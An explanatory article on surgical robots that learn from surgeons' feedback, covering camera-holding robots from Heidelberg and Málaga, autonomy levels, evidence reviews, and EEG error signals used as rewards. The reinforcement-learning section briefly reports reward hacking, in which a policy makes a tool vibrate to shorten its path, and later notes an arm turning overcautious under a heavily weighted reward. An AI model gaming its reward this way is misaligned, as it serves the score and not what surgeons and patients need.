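# Surgical robots that learn from the surgeon: safety and human oversight

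## What it means for a surgical robot to learn from its surgeon

A surgical robot is a machine that moves instruments or a camera for a surgeon during an operation. The common kind is in effect a very precise remote control. The surgeon sits at a console and watches a three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient, while three or four hinged arms beside the operating table hold the instruments and follow the surgeon's hands. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether such devices may be sold, describes this layout on its web page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* and says the device is "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control. It also does not learn from the surgeon, so after ten thousand stitches its arms follow the surgeon's hands exactly as they did on the first.

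In the third quarter of 2026, surgeons carried out more than 10,000 procedures a day on systems from Intuitive, the maker of the da Vinci robot, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026). Researchers have had a robot complete a complex procedure on experimental tissue, but in hospitals the surgeon still controls the operation (Nordqvist, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, 2026). Surgeons also remotely controlled the humanoid robots from the University of California San Diego that made news in July for operating with no doctor present (Curl, *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, 2026). The FDA is preparing for more autonomous machines and held a workshop on 2 and 3 December, announced in *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026).

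*A learning robot for cognitive camera control in minimally invasive surgery* (Wagner, Bihlmaier and colleagues, 2021) describes a laboratory machine that the group at Heidelberg calls a cognitive robot. It perceives its surroundings, interprets them using stored knowledge, acts, and then learns by using feedback on the action to change that knowledge. Many camera-holding robots can already track the tip of an instrument and keep it in the picture, but they apply the same rule however long they have been in use and whoever is operating.

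Surgeons differ, so a robot that follows a fixed rule may not suit them all. In keyhole surgery, a human assistant usually holds the camera and has to anticipate what that particular surgeon will want to see next. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that take over such assisting jobs. In 20 of them, it found difficulty matching the robot to the surgeon's preferences, which vary with training, experience and approach to the procedure.

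If a surgeon says "zoom out" and the robot moves its camera back, the robot has obeyed, which a machine with a fixed list of voice commands can also do. It has learned only if the instruction changes what it does later, for example by making it start from a wider view the next time the operation reaches that step. A correction is an instruction or movement that changes what the robot is doing now. A feedback signal is anything from the surgeon or an observer that the robot's learning uses, and it can be a correction. An update is the resulting change to the robot's software.

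### When the learning happens

A surgeon operating with a robot that holds the camera might push the camera a centimetre closer every time she works near a large blood vessel, and do this ten times in one operation. The risks depend on when the software uses those ten pushes.

If the robot learns from the surgeon's pushes immediately, it may start moving closer by itself after the third or fourth. Nobody has tested this new behaviour before the robot uses it on the patient. The surgeon may have pushed only because smoke had clouded the picture, and she would then have to notice, while dissecting, that the robot had learned the wrong lesson. The risk of learning during an operation is that such a mistake could do harm before anybody catches it.

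If the robot learns only after the patient has left, engineers can retrain the software that evening and test the new version on a phantom, an artificial body or organ made for practice and experiments. They have time to check the update, so the concern becomes whether it has changed anything else. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, list adapting to new patients without overwriting existing skills among the field's unsolved problems. A version that is better near blood vessels may be worse at another step that nobody thought to retest. The update may also not suit another surgeon who uses the same robot and prefers a wide view.

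A manufacturer can instead collect pushes from many surgeons in many hospitals, train a new version, test it at length, and release it as a locked model, which does not change while in use. Every hospital then has the same robot, and surgeons can get used to it. But a mistake not caught in testing reaches every hospital at once, and the average of everyone's pushes may not suit the surgeon who wanted the camera closer.

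Descriptions of learning robots often don't distinguish between when a robot gathers feedback and when it learns from it, which can be much later. For example, an expert rated the Heidelberg robot's camera work during operations, and the group retrained the robot between one series of operations and the next. In *Teach Me How to Learn*, Gomaa, Feld and colleagues (2023) propose a design for a continuous loop, in which the surgeon first demonstrates a task and then judges the robot's attempts while it goes on learning, but they had not built the system.

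### How a policy comes out of examples or scores

A robot's policy is the learned rule that turns what it senses into its next movement. The policy π takes a situation *s* (the camera picture and the joint positions) and returns an action *a* = π(*s*).

Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce demonstrated actions. The training data pair situations with the actions a surgeon took in them, and the software adjusts π until π(*s*) is close to the surgeon's action across the recorded pairs. This works quickly when good recordings exist. Because π is fitted only to these pairs, the data don't determine what it should do in a situation that no surgeon encountered. Shahid and colleagues call such policies brittle outside the conditions of their training. They also note that collections of demonstrations contain few failures, so a robot has little to copy once something has gone wrong.

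Reinforcement learning needs no example to copy. The robot tries actions and receives a numerical score, called the reward, after each one. The software adjusts the policy π towards the largest expected total reward, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ and so on. A camera robot might earn a point for every second in which both instruments are near the centre of the picture. The method is attractive because the designer never has to specify how the robot should achieve this, but it is dangerous because the policy will exploit any gap between the score and what the surgeon wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. Shahid and colleagues give the example of a policy that keeps a tool's path short by making the tool vibrate.

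A robot that learns by trial and error will try some bad actions, because its choices early in training are partly random. Shahid and colleagues consider such exploration incompatible with an operating room, where a single irreversible movement can perforate tissue. So reinforcement learning for surgery mostly happens in simulators.

Either method can use human feedback. A surgeon's recorded movements can serve as the examples, and her ratings can supply the reward. In a variant called inverse reinforcement learning, software infers from demonstrations a reward that would explain them, so the designer does not have to write one by hand.

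### What the surgeon supplies, and what it costs her

Demonstrations require the least extra effort from a surgeon during the operation, because she provides them by doing her job. Afterwards, someone who knows surgery may have to go through the recordings and mark what was happening and how well it was done.

Someone has to rate the robot repeatedly while it works. This takes attention, so the operating surgeon is badly placed to do it. In Heidelberg, a second expert gave the ratings on a mobile device to avoid disturbing the surgeon. But the robot then learns from that expert's opinion of the view, which may differ from the surgeon's.

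When the surgeon corrects the robot by moving it with her hand, the correction is hard to misread, but she has to let go of an instrument. Speech leaves both hands free, but the system has to recognise the words and interpret vague phrases such as "a bit more". Gestures made with the instruments themselves avoid some of the interruption. In their review, Colan and colleagues report that surgeons using one camera system finished sooner when they gestured than when they stopped to move the camera manually. However, a suturing assistant in the same review identified the surgeon's gestures with only 80% accuracy.

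All of these are explicit feedback, which a person gives on purpose. Implicit feedback comes from measuring the person. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and researchers can search the recording for a reaction to a robot's mistake. They can also use bodily measurements to estimate workload, meaning how hard the surgeon has to concentrate. Implicit signals require no deliberate act, which helps when both of the surgeon's hands are busy. However, the surgeon has to wear sensors, and the software has to infer what a measurement means. A surgeon may be under strain for reasons unrelated to the robot.

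Whatever the signal, it will contain some label noise, which means errors in the human judgements a model learns from. If an observer taps "poor" two seconds late, the camera may have moved to a good view, which then gets the bad rating. Occasional slips tend to average out over thousands of ratings, but consistent ones do not. An observer who is always two seconds late, or who dislikes close views, will teach the robot something false.

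### Autonomy is a separate matter

Discussions of surgical robots usually rank them by autonomy, which has little to do with how much a robot learns. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, sorted every surgical robot they could find among FDA clearances from 2015 to 2023 on a scale from 1 to 5. Of 49 robots, 42 were at level 1, robot assistance, where the surgeon is in continuous control. Four were at level 2, task autonomy, where the robot can carry out preprogrammed actions for one specific task, such as removing prostate tissue with a waterjet along a planned path. Three were at level 3, conditional autonomy, where the system also generates a plan for the individual patient. One takes prostate biopsies, another harvests hair follicles, and the third, TSolution One, mills bone for knee and hip implants while the surgeon watches. Lee and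 colleagues found none at level 4 or 5, which *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* describes as performing whole procedures with minimal human intervention and with none, respectively. The number of authorised systems has since passed 50, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists.

TSolution One removes bone by itself, yet Lee and colleagues found no mention of machine learning in its FDA documents or its marketing. They found FDA-recognised machine learning in only two of the 49 robots, where it helped to match the patient's body to the system's data, steer the camera and take measurements. Three more makers advertised machine learning that did not appear in their FDA summaries. One of them, the maker of the hair-transplant robot, said its software "learns new patterns to deliver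 continuous improvement", a claim about learning patterns in hair follicles. None of the functions that Lee and colleagues describe involves learning from the surgeon at the controls.

Publications differ in how they assign these levels. *Surgery 4.0*, an article from August 2026, places robotic bone milling at level 4, together with laser eye surgery, because the machine performs the step that alters tissue. Lee and colleagues place a bone-milling robot at level 3. They also caution that a level does not measure risk, which depends on the procedure.

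### Where the evidence comes from

Shahid and colleagues provide the broadest recent review of how far learned surgical skills have progressed, covering reinforcement learning, imitation learning and newer models that take instructions in language. They estimate how the studies divide by the most realistic test setting each one used. Ex vivo tests use tissue removed from a body, and in vivo tests take place in a living body.

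| Setting of the tests | Rough share of studies |
|---|---|
| Simulation only | 65–70% |
| Limited laboratory tests, such as rigid phantoms | 15–18% |
| More varied laboratory tests, including ex vivo tissue | 8–12% |
| In vivo, in animals | 3–5% |
| Clinical settings | under 2% |

Shahid and colleagues call these percentages qualitative estimates and say that a formal count is still to come. The sample size is uncertain too. They report 220 included studies, but they also give 220 as the total number of works the article cites, including guidance documents and background reading, so there must be fewer than 220 experiments. They did most of their searching by May 2025. I would be surprised if a proper count changed the order of the rows, but the percentages themselves aren't very reliable.

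They found no report of a robot autonomously carrying out a reinforcement-learning policy in a living patient. The few clinical studies in the bottom row must therefore concern something else.

Skills that succeed in simulation transfer unevenly to physical robots. Shahid and colleagues found seven studies that tested a skill in both settings, and the change in success rate ranged from a drop of 50 percentage points to a gain of 10. In a task that involved moving chosen points inside soft tissue, a policy that succeeded nearly every time in simulation succeeded about 73% of the time on the physical robot. Current simulators do not routinely include bleeding, smoke or worn instruments. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or an evaluation designed around regulators' requirements.

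Much of that research involves no surgeon, since the reward is usually a formula based on distances and accuracy. The studies that Colan and colleagues reviewed are more relevant, because each had to report how people fared when working with the robot. Of their evaluations, 62% used phantoms, 19% simulation and 19% ex vivo tissue. None took place in a living body, but the selection criteria named only those three settings as examples, so the reviewers may have left out work in live animals.

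## A camera robot trained on one surgeon's operations

The Heidelberg camera robot is an early example of a surgical robot that changed its behaviour in response to people's judgements of its work. Wagner and colleagues published their experiments in 2021, but *Learning Dynamic Spatial Relations* (Bihlmaier, 2016) had already described the method and a study on a phantom. The robot therefore predates the large vision and language models used in some newer camera robots.

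The robot's task was to hold the camera while a surgeon removed part of the rectum through small incisions. Guiding the camera is demanding in this operation because freeing the colon requires long, steady movements in one direction, while in the narrow pelvis the camera has to follow the instruments closely. The patient was a life-sized phantom with a colon made from a cloth tube stuffed with cotton wool and covered in latex.

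### How a rating became a camera movement

Tracking cameras outside the phantom followed the instruments and the robot's own camera. The software used this tracking data to calculate where each instrument appeared in the robot camera's image, so it did not have to find the instruments in the video.

A surgical expert reviewed recordings of operations in which a human assistant controlled the camera, and rated the view as good, neutral or poor. In a good view, the surgeon could work comfortably, the region of interest was in the centre and the camera did not need to move. In a neutral view, the surgeon could still work but the region was off-centre. In a poor view, the region was outside the picture and the surgeon could not do the task. The expert also marked which of 13 surgical steps, such as dividing the artery, was under way.

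The software used these ratings to train a random forest for each step. A random forest is a collection of decision trees whose votes are combined. Each tree here reaches a rating through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an instrument is more than a certain distance from the camera. The forest for step *k* is a function *f*ₖ(*p*, *c*) that takes the instrument positions *p* and a camera position *c* and returns good, neutral or poor.

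The function *f*ₖ only rates camera positions, so the software used it to compare many possible positions, looked for a good one and planned a path to it. If the current view was already good, the software considered only neighbouring positions. Otherwise it spread the same amount of computation over a wider area. It also suppressed positions very close to where the camera had just been, which stopped the camera from moving back and forth.

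This design lets an engineer look up the rating of any camera position before the robot moves, but its three grades carry little information. A "poor" label does not record whether the camera was too close, too far away or pointing at the wrong organ.

An expert went on rating the view while the robot worked, and the group used those ratings when it retrained the forests between series.

### Sixteen operations with the robot

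One surgeon performed every operation. In the first 20, the same human assistant held the camera. The first operation took 4,265 seconds and the eighth took 1,465. By then the surgeon had got used to the phantom, and the remaining 12 averaged 1,325 seconds.

The group then replaced the assistant with two robots: VIKY, a small camera holder certified for medical use, and a KUKA industrial arm with seven joints. Each assisted in five operations using forests trained on the human-assisted recordings. (According to the paper's abstract, the training data came only from operations after the surgeon's learning curve, but the methods section also includes the earlier ones.) The group then retrained the KUKA arm only on data from VIKY's five operations, and it assisted in five more. Finally, they retrained it on data from its own two series, and it assisted in one more operation.

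The table gives the results for the KUKA arm. A takeover means the surgeon switched the robot out of automatic mode and controlled it directly, either on a touch display or by pushing the arm.

| KUKA arm | Training data | Average duration | Good views | Poor views | Time in automatic mode | Takeovers per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First series (5 operations) | Human-assisted operations | 1,704 s | 38.6% | 7.9% | 62.4% | 21.8 |
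| Second series (5 operations) | VIKY's operations | 1,406 s | 49.4% | 4.1% | 85.4% | 10.4 |
| Last stage (1 operation) | KUKA's first two series | 1,197 s | 56.2% | 2.8% | 85.1% | 14 |

### Did the robot get better?

The best statistical evidence is the change between the first and second series. Time in automatic mode rose by 23 percentage points and takeovers halved. Wagner and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for both changes, meaning that fewer than one in a thousand experiments would show a difference this large if the two series were really alike. Duration also fell by about five minutes (p = 0.1) and good views increased, but neither change was statistically significant.

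The data don't show that the robot was a better camera holder than the practised human assistant it replaced. Operations in the second series were slightly slower than those with the assistant. The last stage adds little evidence because it was a single operation. It took 128 seconds less than the average with the assistant, but the human-assisted operations had a standard deviation of 144 seconds, so such a time would have been unremarkable with the assistant too. It also needed more takeovers than the average operation in the second series.

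The surgeon may also have been learning. Wagner and colleagues attribute the improvement to the robot because he had already learned the operation, but he was still learning to operate with a robot. He had done ten operations with one by the start of the KUKA arm's second series. He might have learned to keep his instruments where the camera would follow, or stopped correcting views that had annoyed him at first, and either would reduce takeovers. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that operations can get shorter as a surgeon gets used to the robot. They could have checked by using the first version of the software again for a few operations at the end. If takeovers had climbed back towards 22, the improvement could be attributed to the retraining.

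In the first series on each robot, the camera never zoomed in by itself, and the surgeon had to direct it closer by hand at some steps, such as opening the lining of the pelvis. After retraining on recordings that included those manual movements, the robot zoomed in unprompted. This change is hard to attribute to the surgeon, whose growing patience couldn't make the camera zoom in. It was observed, not measured, but I find it more persuasive than the durations.

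In their review, Colan and colleagues list the robot as camera guidance that adapts to the surgeon's preferences. But the experiment included only one surgeon, and somebody else rated the views, so nobody could tell whether the robot had learned this surgeon's preferences or camera work that any surgeon would like. Testing that would take at least a second surgeon, ideally one with different habits. Wagner and colleagues leave individual preferences to future work.

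They also did not compare the robot with one that only follows the instrument tips. They say they still have to show that their approach has an advantage over that much simpler method.

### The need for a second expert

Having a second expert rate the view frees the surgeon from that task, but every operation that teaches the robot then occupies two people who know the procedure. Ebrahimzadeh, Esmaeili and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Consensus on Criteria for the Automated Assessment of Laparoscopic Camera Navigation*, note the same obstacle in training human camera assistants, where expert rating takes a long time and experienced surgeons have little time to spare.

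The Heidelberg team also used the expert's ratings both to train the robot and to score how well it had learned. A robot that had picked up the expert's mistakes would therefore have received good marks for them. Wagner and colleagues don't describe hiding from the expert which version of the software was running, so the expert's expectations could have influenced the marks as well.

Better ways of rating existed. In *Rating of camera navigation skills in colorectal surgery* (Huettl, Lang and colleagues, 2020), four people scored human camera assistants in recordings of 20 real bowel operations, without knowing who was operating. They counted errors, such as a tilted horizon or a target out of view, along with the surgeon's spoken commands and manual corrections. Their scores agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each rater's scores also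 separated experienced assistants from inexperienced ones, even when the rater watched only the middle half of an operation, which saved 42 minutes on average.

Huettl and colleagues found no significant correlation between the quality of the camera work and the length of the operation. They consider time a reasonable measure only in standardised simulations, because in a real operation it also depends on the patient and the surgeon's experience. Wagner and colleagues used a standardised phantom, so duration is a reasonable measure in their study. But a hospital could not judge a retrained camera robot by whether operations on patients got shorter.

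Software might eventually do some of the rating. Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues divided camera work into 14 aspects, asked 23 surgeons how important each was, and compared the answers with what computer vision can measure. The surgeons rated field of view, focus and centring highest. Those with up to five years of keyhole experience answered much like those with more, although the sample was too small for a statistical comparison. If surgeons broadly agree on the basics, a robot could learn those from automatic measurements, and the few available experts could judge the rest.

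Wagner and colleagues preferred to use the surgeon's corrections directly as feedback in future, which would make the second expert unnecessary. A correction comes from the person who needs the view, and it shows where the camera should have been. But a surgeon in the middle of a difficult dissection may put up with a bad view, and a missing correction would then count as approval.

### What kept the camera within bounds

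For safety, the software confined the camera to the region it had occupied under human guidance, which kept it from touching the phantom's wall. This limit did not depend on the learned ratings, so even a badly trained forest could not send the camera outside the region. The limit suits a phantom, which has the same shape every time, but a region recorded in one patient might be too large for a smaller patient.

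The robot also depended on a person to select the current surgical step during the operation, using the same web interface that collected the ratings. Each step had its own forest, so if the person forgot to change the step, the robot would have kept evaluating views with the previous step's forest. Wagner and colleagues expected that software would eventually recognise the step automatically. That would remove the manual task, but a recognition error would also make the robot use the wrong forest, and the surgeon might find this harder to notice than a forgotten selection.

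The researchers rejected reinforcement learning on a working robot, calling the interaction it requires between the robot and its surroundings "a severe safety issue in medical robotics". They chose offline reinforcement learning instead, which trains a policy on recordings of past operations, so no patient is exposed to trial and error during training.

The tests on the phantom were also simpler because the camera looked straight ahead, whereas most surgeons prefer one angled at 30 degrees for this operation. An angled camera can look around a structure by rotating, which gives the robot one more movement to learn.

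### Learning by trial and error in Málaga

A group at the University of Málaga let a camera robot learn by trial and error with people at the controls. Magnets held its small camera against the inside of the abdominal wall, and an arm outside the body moved it around. *Transferring Know-How for an Autonomous Camera Robotic Assistant* (Rivas-Blanco, Perez-del-Pulgar and colleagues, 2019) describes this earlier robot, which both followed the instruments and adopted a preset view for each stage of the task. Reinforcement learning set the balance between these two behaviours.

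The camera aimed at a point *F* = *wT* + (1 − *w*)*M*, where *T* is the position of the moving instruments, *M* is a landmark for the current stage, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. At *w* = 1 the camera simply followed the instruments. Users stored their preferred angle and zoom for each stage by hand. The robot learned *w* from feedback: after each stage the user rated their satisfaction, and the software combined this with the number of corrections and the time taken to produce a reward between −10 and 10. Satisfaction counted most. The software kept a running value *Q* for each choice of *w* at each stage and updated it by the rule

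*Q* ← 0.7 *Q* + 0.3 (reward + 0.9 *Q*ₙₑₓₜ),

where *Q*ₙₑₓₜ is the highest value available at the next stage. Old experience therefore outweighed any single new rating.

This robot updated at the end of every stage, so unlike the Heidelberg robot, it changed while its user was still working with it. Its software also experimented on the user by choosing *w* at random 40% of the time in the first ten runs of the task and 20% of the time in the last five. On the thirteenth run, one user disliked a randomly chosen setting and gave it a negative reward.

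The randomly chosen camera views did no harm, because the task was moving rubber rings between pegs. The design also limited how bad a view could be, since every setting mixed two sensible behaviours. A random view would matter more to a surgeon who is about to cut.

The evidence that the robot learned personal preferences is thin. Five non-experts took part, with 15 runs each. The group treated the setting that the software chose most often as the user's preference, and it accounted for 59% to 70% of the choices. A setting that happened to earn a good reward early was more likely to be chosen again, so two people with identical tastes could have ended up with different settings. In a separate experiment with fixed settings, users made no corrections when the two behaviours were mixed evenly, so personal learning could not have reduced corrections further. The group also tested the magnetic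 camera in a live pig, but to assess the hardware and the picture, not the learning.

Rivas-Blanco and colleagues then moved to imitation learning, because their earlier robot needed an exhaustive hand-built model of camera control. A surgeon moved the rings for about 43 minutes while an assistant guided the camera, and the software fitted a statistical model of where the camera tends to be for each position of the instruments. The surgeon and assistant agreed beforehand on how the camera should behave, to keep individual preferences out of the data. The trained robot then guided the camera for ten minutes without a manual correction.

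During that test a ring fell off the board, and the surgeon reached for it outside the area covered in training. The camera followed, moving further left than in any demonstration, and kept the instruments in view. A limit like Heidelberg's, drawn around the positions used in training, would have stopped the camera. So a limit that protects the patient from a badly trained robot can also block a useful response to something unexpected. For real surgery, Rivas-Blanco and colleagues call for a way for the surgeon to take control and a separate supervisory system to keep the camera inside a safe region, but they do not specify how to draw that region inside a patient.

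### Camera strategies learned in advance

Newer camera robots learn from much more material, but two examples from 2026 do all their learning before the operation starts. In *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 109 gallbladder removals. Software picked out moments when the camera needed to respond, such as when an instrument pulled on tissue or the lens got dirty, and recorded how the camera had moved. It then grouped similar moments into 12 strategies, including holding still, approaching slowly and withdrawing when the lens was dirty.

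This removes the need for someone to rate every view, but it assumes that the people holding the camera in the recordings did it well. Zhou and colleagues made that assumption more reasonable by using expert recordings and selected public videos with good camera work. They also asked three surgeons to label sample clips from each group, and about four in five clips received their group's most common label.

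A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text, learned to predict the strategy and the direction of the next movement. Ten times a second, it chooses left, right or neither; up, down or neither; and in, out or neither. A conventional controller decides how far to move and keeps the camera pivoting around the incision, within fixed limits on speed and position. As in Heidelberg, ordinary software limits the movements that the learned model proposes.

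Zhou and colleagues compared the robot with a junior surgeon holding the camera, in nine trials each on a silicone phantom and on pig intestine and stomach. With the robot, the instrument tip was on average 89 pixels from its intended place in the picture, against 137 with the human, and the picture shook 62% less. But the controller is designed to reduce that distance, and no one assessed whether the surgeons preferred the robot's view. The human centred a new target faster than the robot, which took 7.7 seconds, because a person can anticipate a sudden movement.

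The surgeon can adjust the view by saying "closer" or "upward". Surgeons sometimes had to repeat themselves two or three times, but the system never carried out a wrong command. The robot does not learn from these corrections.

The robot also withdraws the camera by itself when the lens is badly fogged or dirty, so that an assistant can clean it. The view returns after about 25 seconds. This is useful if the surgeon has stopped but awkward if she is holding a bleeding vessel, and the robot can detect dirt correctly but still withdraw the camera at a bad time.

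Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance*, used the same type of phantom as Wagner and colleagues. They trained a single policy to carry out six spoken requests, using 235 demonstrations that lasted about 40 minutes in all. It succeeded ten times out of ten when focusing on a region, widening the view or stopping, eight out of ten when finding or following an instrument tip, and five out of ten when levelling the horizon. Successful attempts at levelling took 36 seconds on average, against 10 for a person. The policy receives only the current image, so it has no record of where the camera has already pointed or which way it has just turned.

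The policy learned to "stop" from nine minutes of demonstrations in which the camera stayed still while the instruments moved, were idle or worked out of view. It succeeded in all ten trials, but a policy that failed to stop one time in five would still pass such a test about one time in nine. A switch that cuts power to the motors works regardless of what the policy has learned.

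## Using an observer's brain signals to grade a robot's actions

The Heidelberg camera robot needed an expert to keep rating its view. Some researchers hope to get such ratings from EEG recordings instead, because the brain responds differently to an action that looks wrong. If software could recognise that response, an observer could grade a robot just by watching it, and the operating surgeon might one day do so without stopping work.

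Researchers call the brain's response to a mistake an error-related potential. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026), a review of 13 studies, describes its classic form as a dip in voltage over the front and middle of the head about 80 milliseconds after a person makes a mistake, followed by a larger rise between 200 and 500 milliseconds. The brain also responds involuntarily when a machine or another person makes the mistake.

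A single brain response is hard to pick out from the noise of blinks, muscles and other brain activity, so training a robot this way takes two rounds of learning. First, a person watches robot actions that the researchers already know to be right or wrong, and a program called a decoder learns to tell the two sets of recordings apart. Then the robot acts, the decoder estimates the probability *p* that the person saw a mistake, and the software converts *p* into a reward that the robot learns from. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) set the reward to 0.5 − *p*, which is positive when a mistake is unlikely and negative when it is likely.

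Brain signals are attractive for surgery because nobody has to write the reward as a formula. According to *Brain-Computer Interface for Medical Robotics*, a project page from the Stuttgart research institute Fraunhofer IAO, such a formula for keyhole surgery would require extensive expert knowledge and a measurement of every relevant quantity.

### A robot arm that learned what gestures meant

In 2017, a group in Bremen used error signals as the only reward for a robot arm. The arm could move left, right or forward, and a person directed it with hand gestures. The software had to learn which gesture went with which movement, starting from three examples of each gesture made by someone else. It gave a movement a reward of 1 if the decoder found no error signal in either of two overlapping stretches of EEG, and 0 otherwise. It updated its choices after every movement, so this robot learned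 while the person was using it.

Seven people tried a simulated arm and seven tried a real one. The decoder's balanced accuracy was 91% in simulation and 90% with the real arm, where individual results ranged from 73% to 98%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong movements the decoder flags and the share of right movements it leaves alone. In simulation, the arm made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first.

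The test was favourable because the person had just made the gesture, knew what should follow, and could see at once if the arm went the wrong way. Each user of the real arm also watched it for about 48 minutes beforehand to train the decoder on their signals. Most other groups have had less success. The average accuracies that Achanccaray and colleagues list range from 54% to 87.2%, and all 13 studies took place in laboratories.

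Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (2023), in *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, gave a simulated arm a longer task, carrying a block around a wall to a target. Three people graded its movements through EEG and three by pressing keys. Their grades trained a model of human feedback that guided the arm's early exploration, and the arm then learned from a reward for reaching the target. It learned faster with the EEG feedback than with the target reward alone, and about as well as with the key presses. But three people per group are too few to show that the two kinds of feedback are equally good. Before each movement, a green arrow showed the observers the correct direction, so they only had to compare the movement with the arrow.

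How much a robot should rely on such a noisy reward is a separate problem. Kim, Shin and Jang trained a simulated arm to carry an object past obstacles, adding the brain-based reward to the usual reward for success. The arm succeeded 22% of the time without the brain signals and 37% with a moderate weight on them. With the heaviest weight, success fell to 14% and the arm became overcautious. The EEG came from an existing dataset of 12 people watching a different robot. Kim and colleagues do not explain how they matched those recordings to the simulated arm's movements, so it is hard to tell what the arm learned from them.

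### Sixteen people watch a robot press on organs

The Stuttgart group then moved to a surgical setting. In *Evaluating robotic actions*, Lingelbach, Rips and colleagues (2025) showed 1,000 video clips of a robot arm working on a model torso to 16 volunteers with no surgical experience. In each 1.5-second clip, the robot tried to press a rod, used in place of a scalpel, against a kidney, the stomach or the spleen.

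Small lights marked the target and went out if the robot pressed hard enough in the right place. If it missed or pressed too lightly, some or all stayed lit. On the left kidney, the robot had to draw the rod along a row of seven lights. Out of every 100 clips, 65 showed a good action and 35 a bad one. The volunteers judged each action silently while 64 electrodes recorded their EEG. An earlier test with nine people had confirmed that viewers could tell the good clips from the bad.

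Lingelbach and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each volunteer on most of that person's recordings and tested it on the rest. They scored the decoders by AUC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. Signals from the first 700 milliseconds of the clip gave an AUC of 59.98, those from 700 to 1,350 milliseconds gave 58.37, and those from 1,350 to 2,000 milliseconds gave the best result, 67.19.

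The recordings for good and bad actions began to differ about 440 milliseconds into the clip and stayed different almost to the end of the two seconds analysed, but the classic error response did not appear. Lingelbach and colleagues interpret the lasting difference as continued attention and evaluation. A decoder built to detect only the classic dip and rise could therefore miss much of what distinguishes a bad surgical action.

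Lingelbach and colleagues showed volunteers recordings and decoded their reactions afterwards, so the reactions could not change what the robot did. The study did not train a robot. Fraunhofer IAO reports that its project also built a simulated demonstration of a laparoscopic robot with EEG feedback, but gives no figures for whether the robot improved.

### What an AUC of 67 means in practice

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve shows the share of bad actions a decoder catches and the share of good ones it wrongly flags as the alarm threshold changes. An AUC of 67.19 means that if one bad clip and one good clip are picked at random, the decoder gives the bad one the higher error score about 67% of the time.

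The number of false alarms also depends on where the threshold is and how often the robot makes mistakes. To illustrate this, suppose that the error scores for good and bad actions follow two normal curves of equal width, with their centres *d* standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. An AUC of 0.6719 gives *d* ≈ 0.63, so the two curves overlap heavily. With the threshold halfway between their centres, the decoder catches Φ(*d*/2), or about 62%, of the bad actions. This is its sensitivity. It also leaves about 62% of the good actions alone, which is its specificity.

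Suppose a robot performs 1,000 actions, 50 of them bad. The table shows what the decoder would do at three thresholds. The last row gives the same calculation for a detector with 91% sensitivity and specificity, like the average in the Bremen simulation.

| Detector | Bad actions flagged (of 50) | Good actions flagged (of 950) | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC 67.19, balanced threshold | 31 | 358 | 8% |
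| AUC 67.19, set to catch 95% of bad actions | 48 | 803 | 6% |
| AUC 67.19, set to flag only 5% of good actions | 8 | 48 | 14% |
| 91% sensitivity and specificity | 46 | 86 | 35% |

At the balanced threshold, 92% of the alarms would be false. A more sensitive setting would flag about 85% of the good actions, and a surgeon would soon ignore the detector or switch it off. Even with the Bremen detector, two alarms in three would be false.

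Laboratory tests can hide this problem because their robots make so many mistakes. If 35% of the actions were bad, as in the Stuttgart clips, 47% of the alarms at the balanced threshold would be correct. In most of the studies Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the researchers programmed the robot to make errors in 20% to 35% of trials. A robot that failed that often would be unfit for surgery, and as it improved, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

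A decoder can be less accurate when it is used to train a robot than when it is used to raise an alarm, because occasional errors tend to average out in training. If ten people watched the same action and their decoders erred independently, averaging the scores would raise both sensitivity and specificity from 62% to about 84%. Averaging would not remove a mistake that all ten people made, such as overlooking a press that was slightly too light.

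### The signal comes late

The clips lasted 1,500 milliseconds and the best signals came between 1,350 and 2,000 milliseconds, so most of the useful evidence arrived after the action had finished. The task caused part of this delay, because volunteers could reject an action as soon as the rod missed but could approve one only after checking its position, length and pressure.

These times run from the start of the clip. The delay after the mistake was shorter, but Lingelbach and colleagues could not measure it exactly because they did not know when each volunteer noticed the problem. They estimate the delay at a few hundred milliseconds after a person detects an error, which they say may limit the use of such signals for stopping a robot in time. They also recommend that future decoders focus on signals more than 1,000 milliseconds after a person's eyes show that they have noticed something.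 An instrument moving at 10 millimetres a second would travel a centimetre in 1,000 milliseconds.

A late signal can still be useful for training after an operation if the software matches it to the right action. This was easy with the clips because each showed a single action followed by a pause. It would be harder with a robot that moves continuously, where a late signal has the same drawback as a late tap on a rating screen.

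*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) proposes a way to avoid the delay in self-driving cars. A model learns to predict a person's brain response from the camera image, and the prediction becomes part of the car's reward, so nobody has to wear electrodes while the car learns to drive. A surgical version could grade an image immediately, but it would only predict an observer's brain response, and would add its own errors to those in the EEG.

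### The lights may have helped the decoder

A more basic problem was that the lights went out after a good action and stayed on after a bad one, so the two kinds of clip looked different. The decoder may have partly detected the brain's response to a light, which would not help with real organs.

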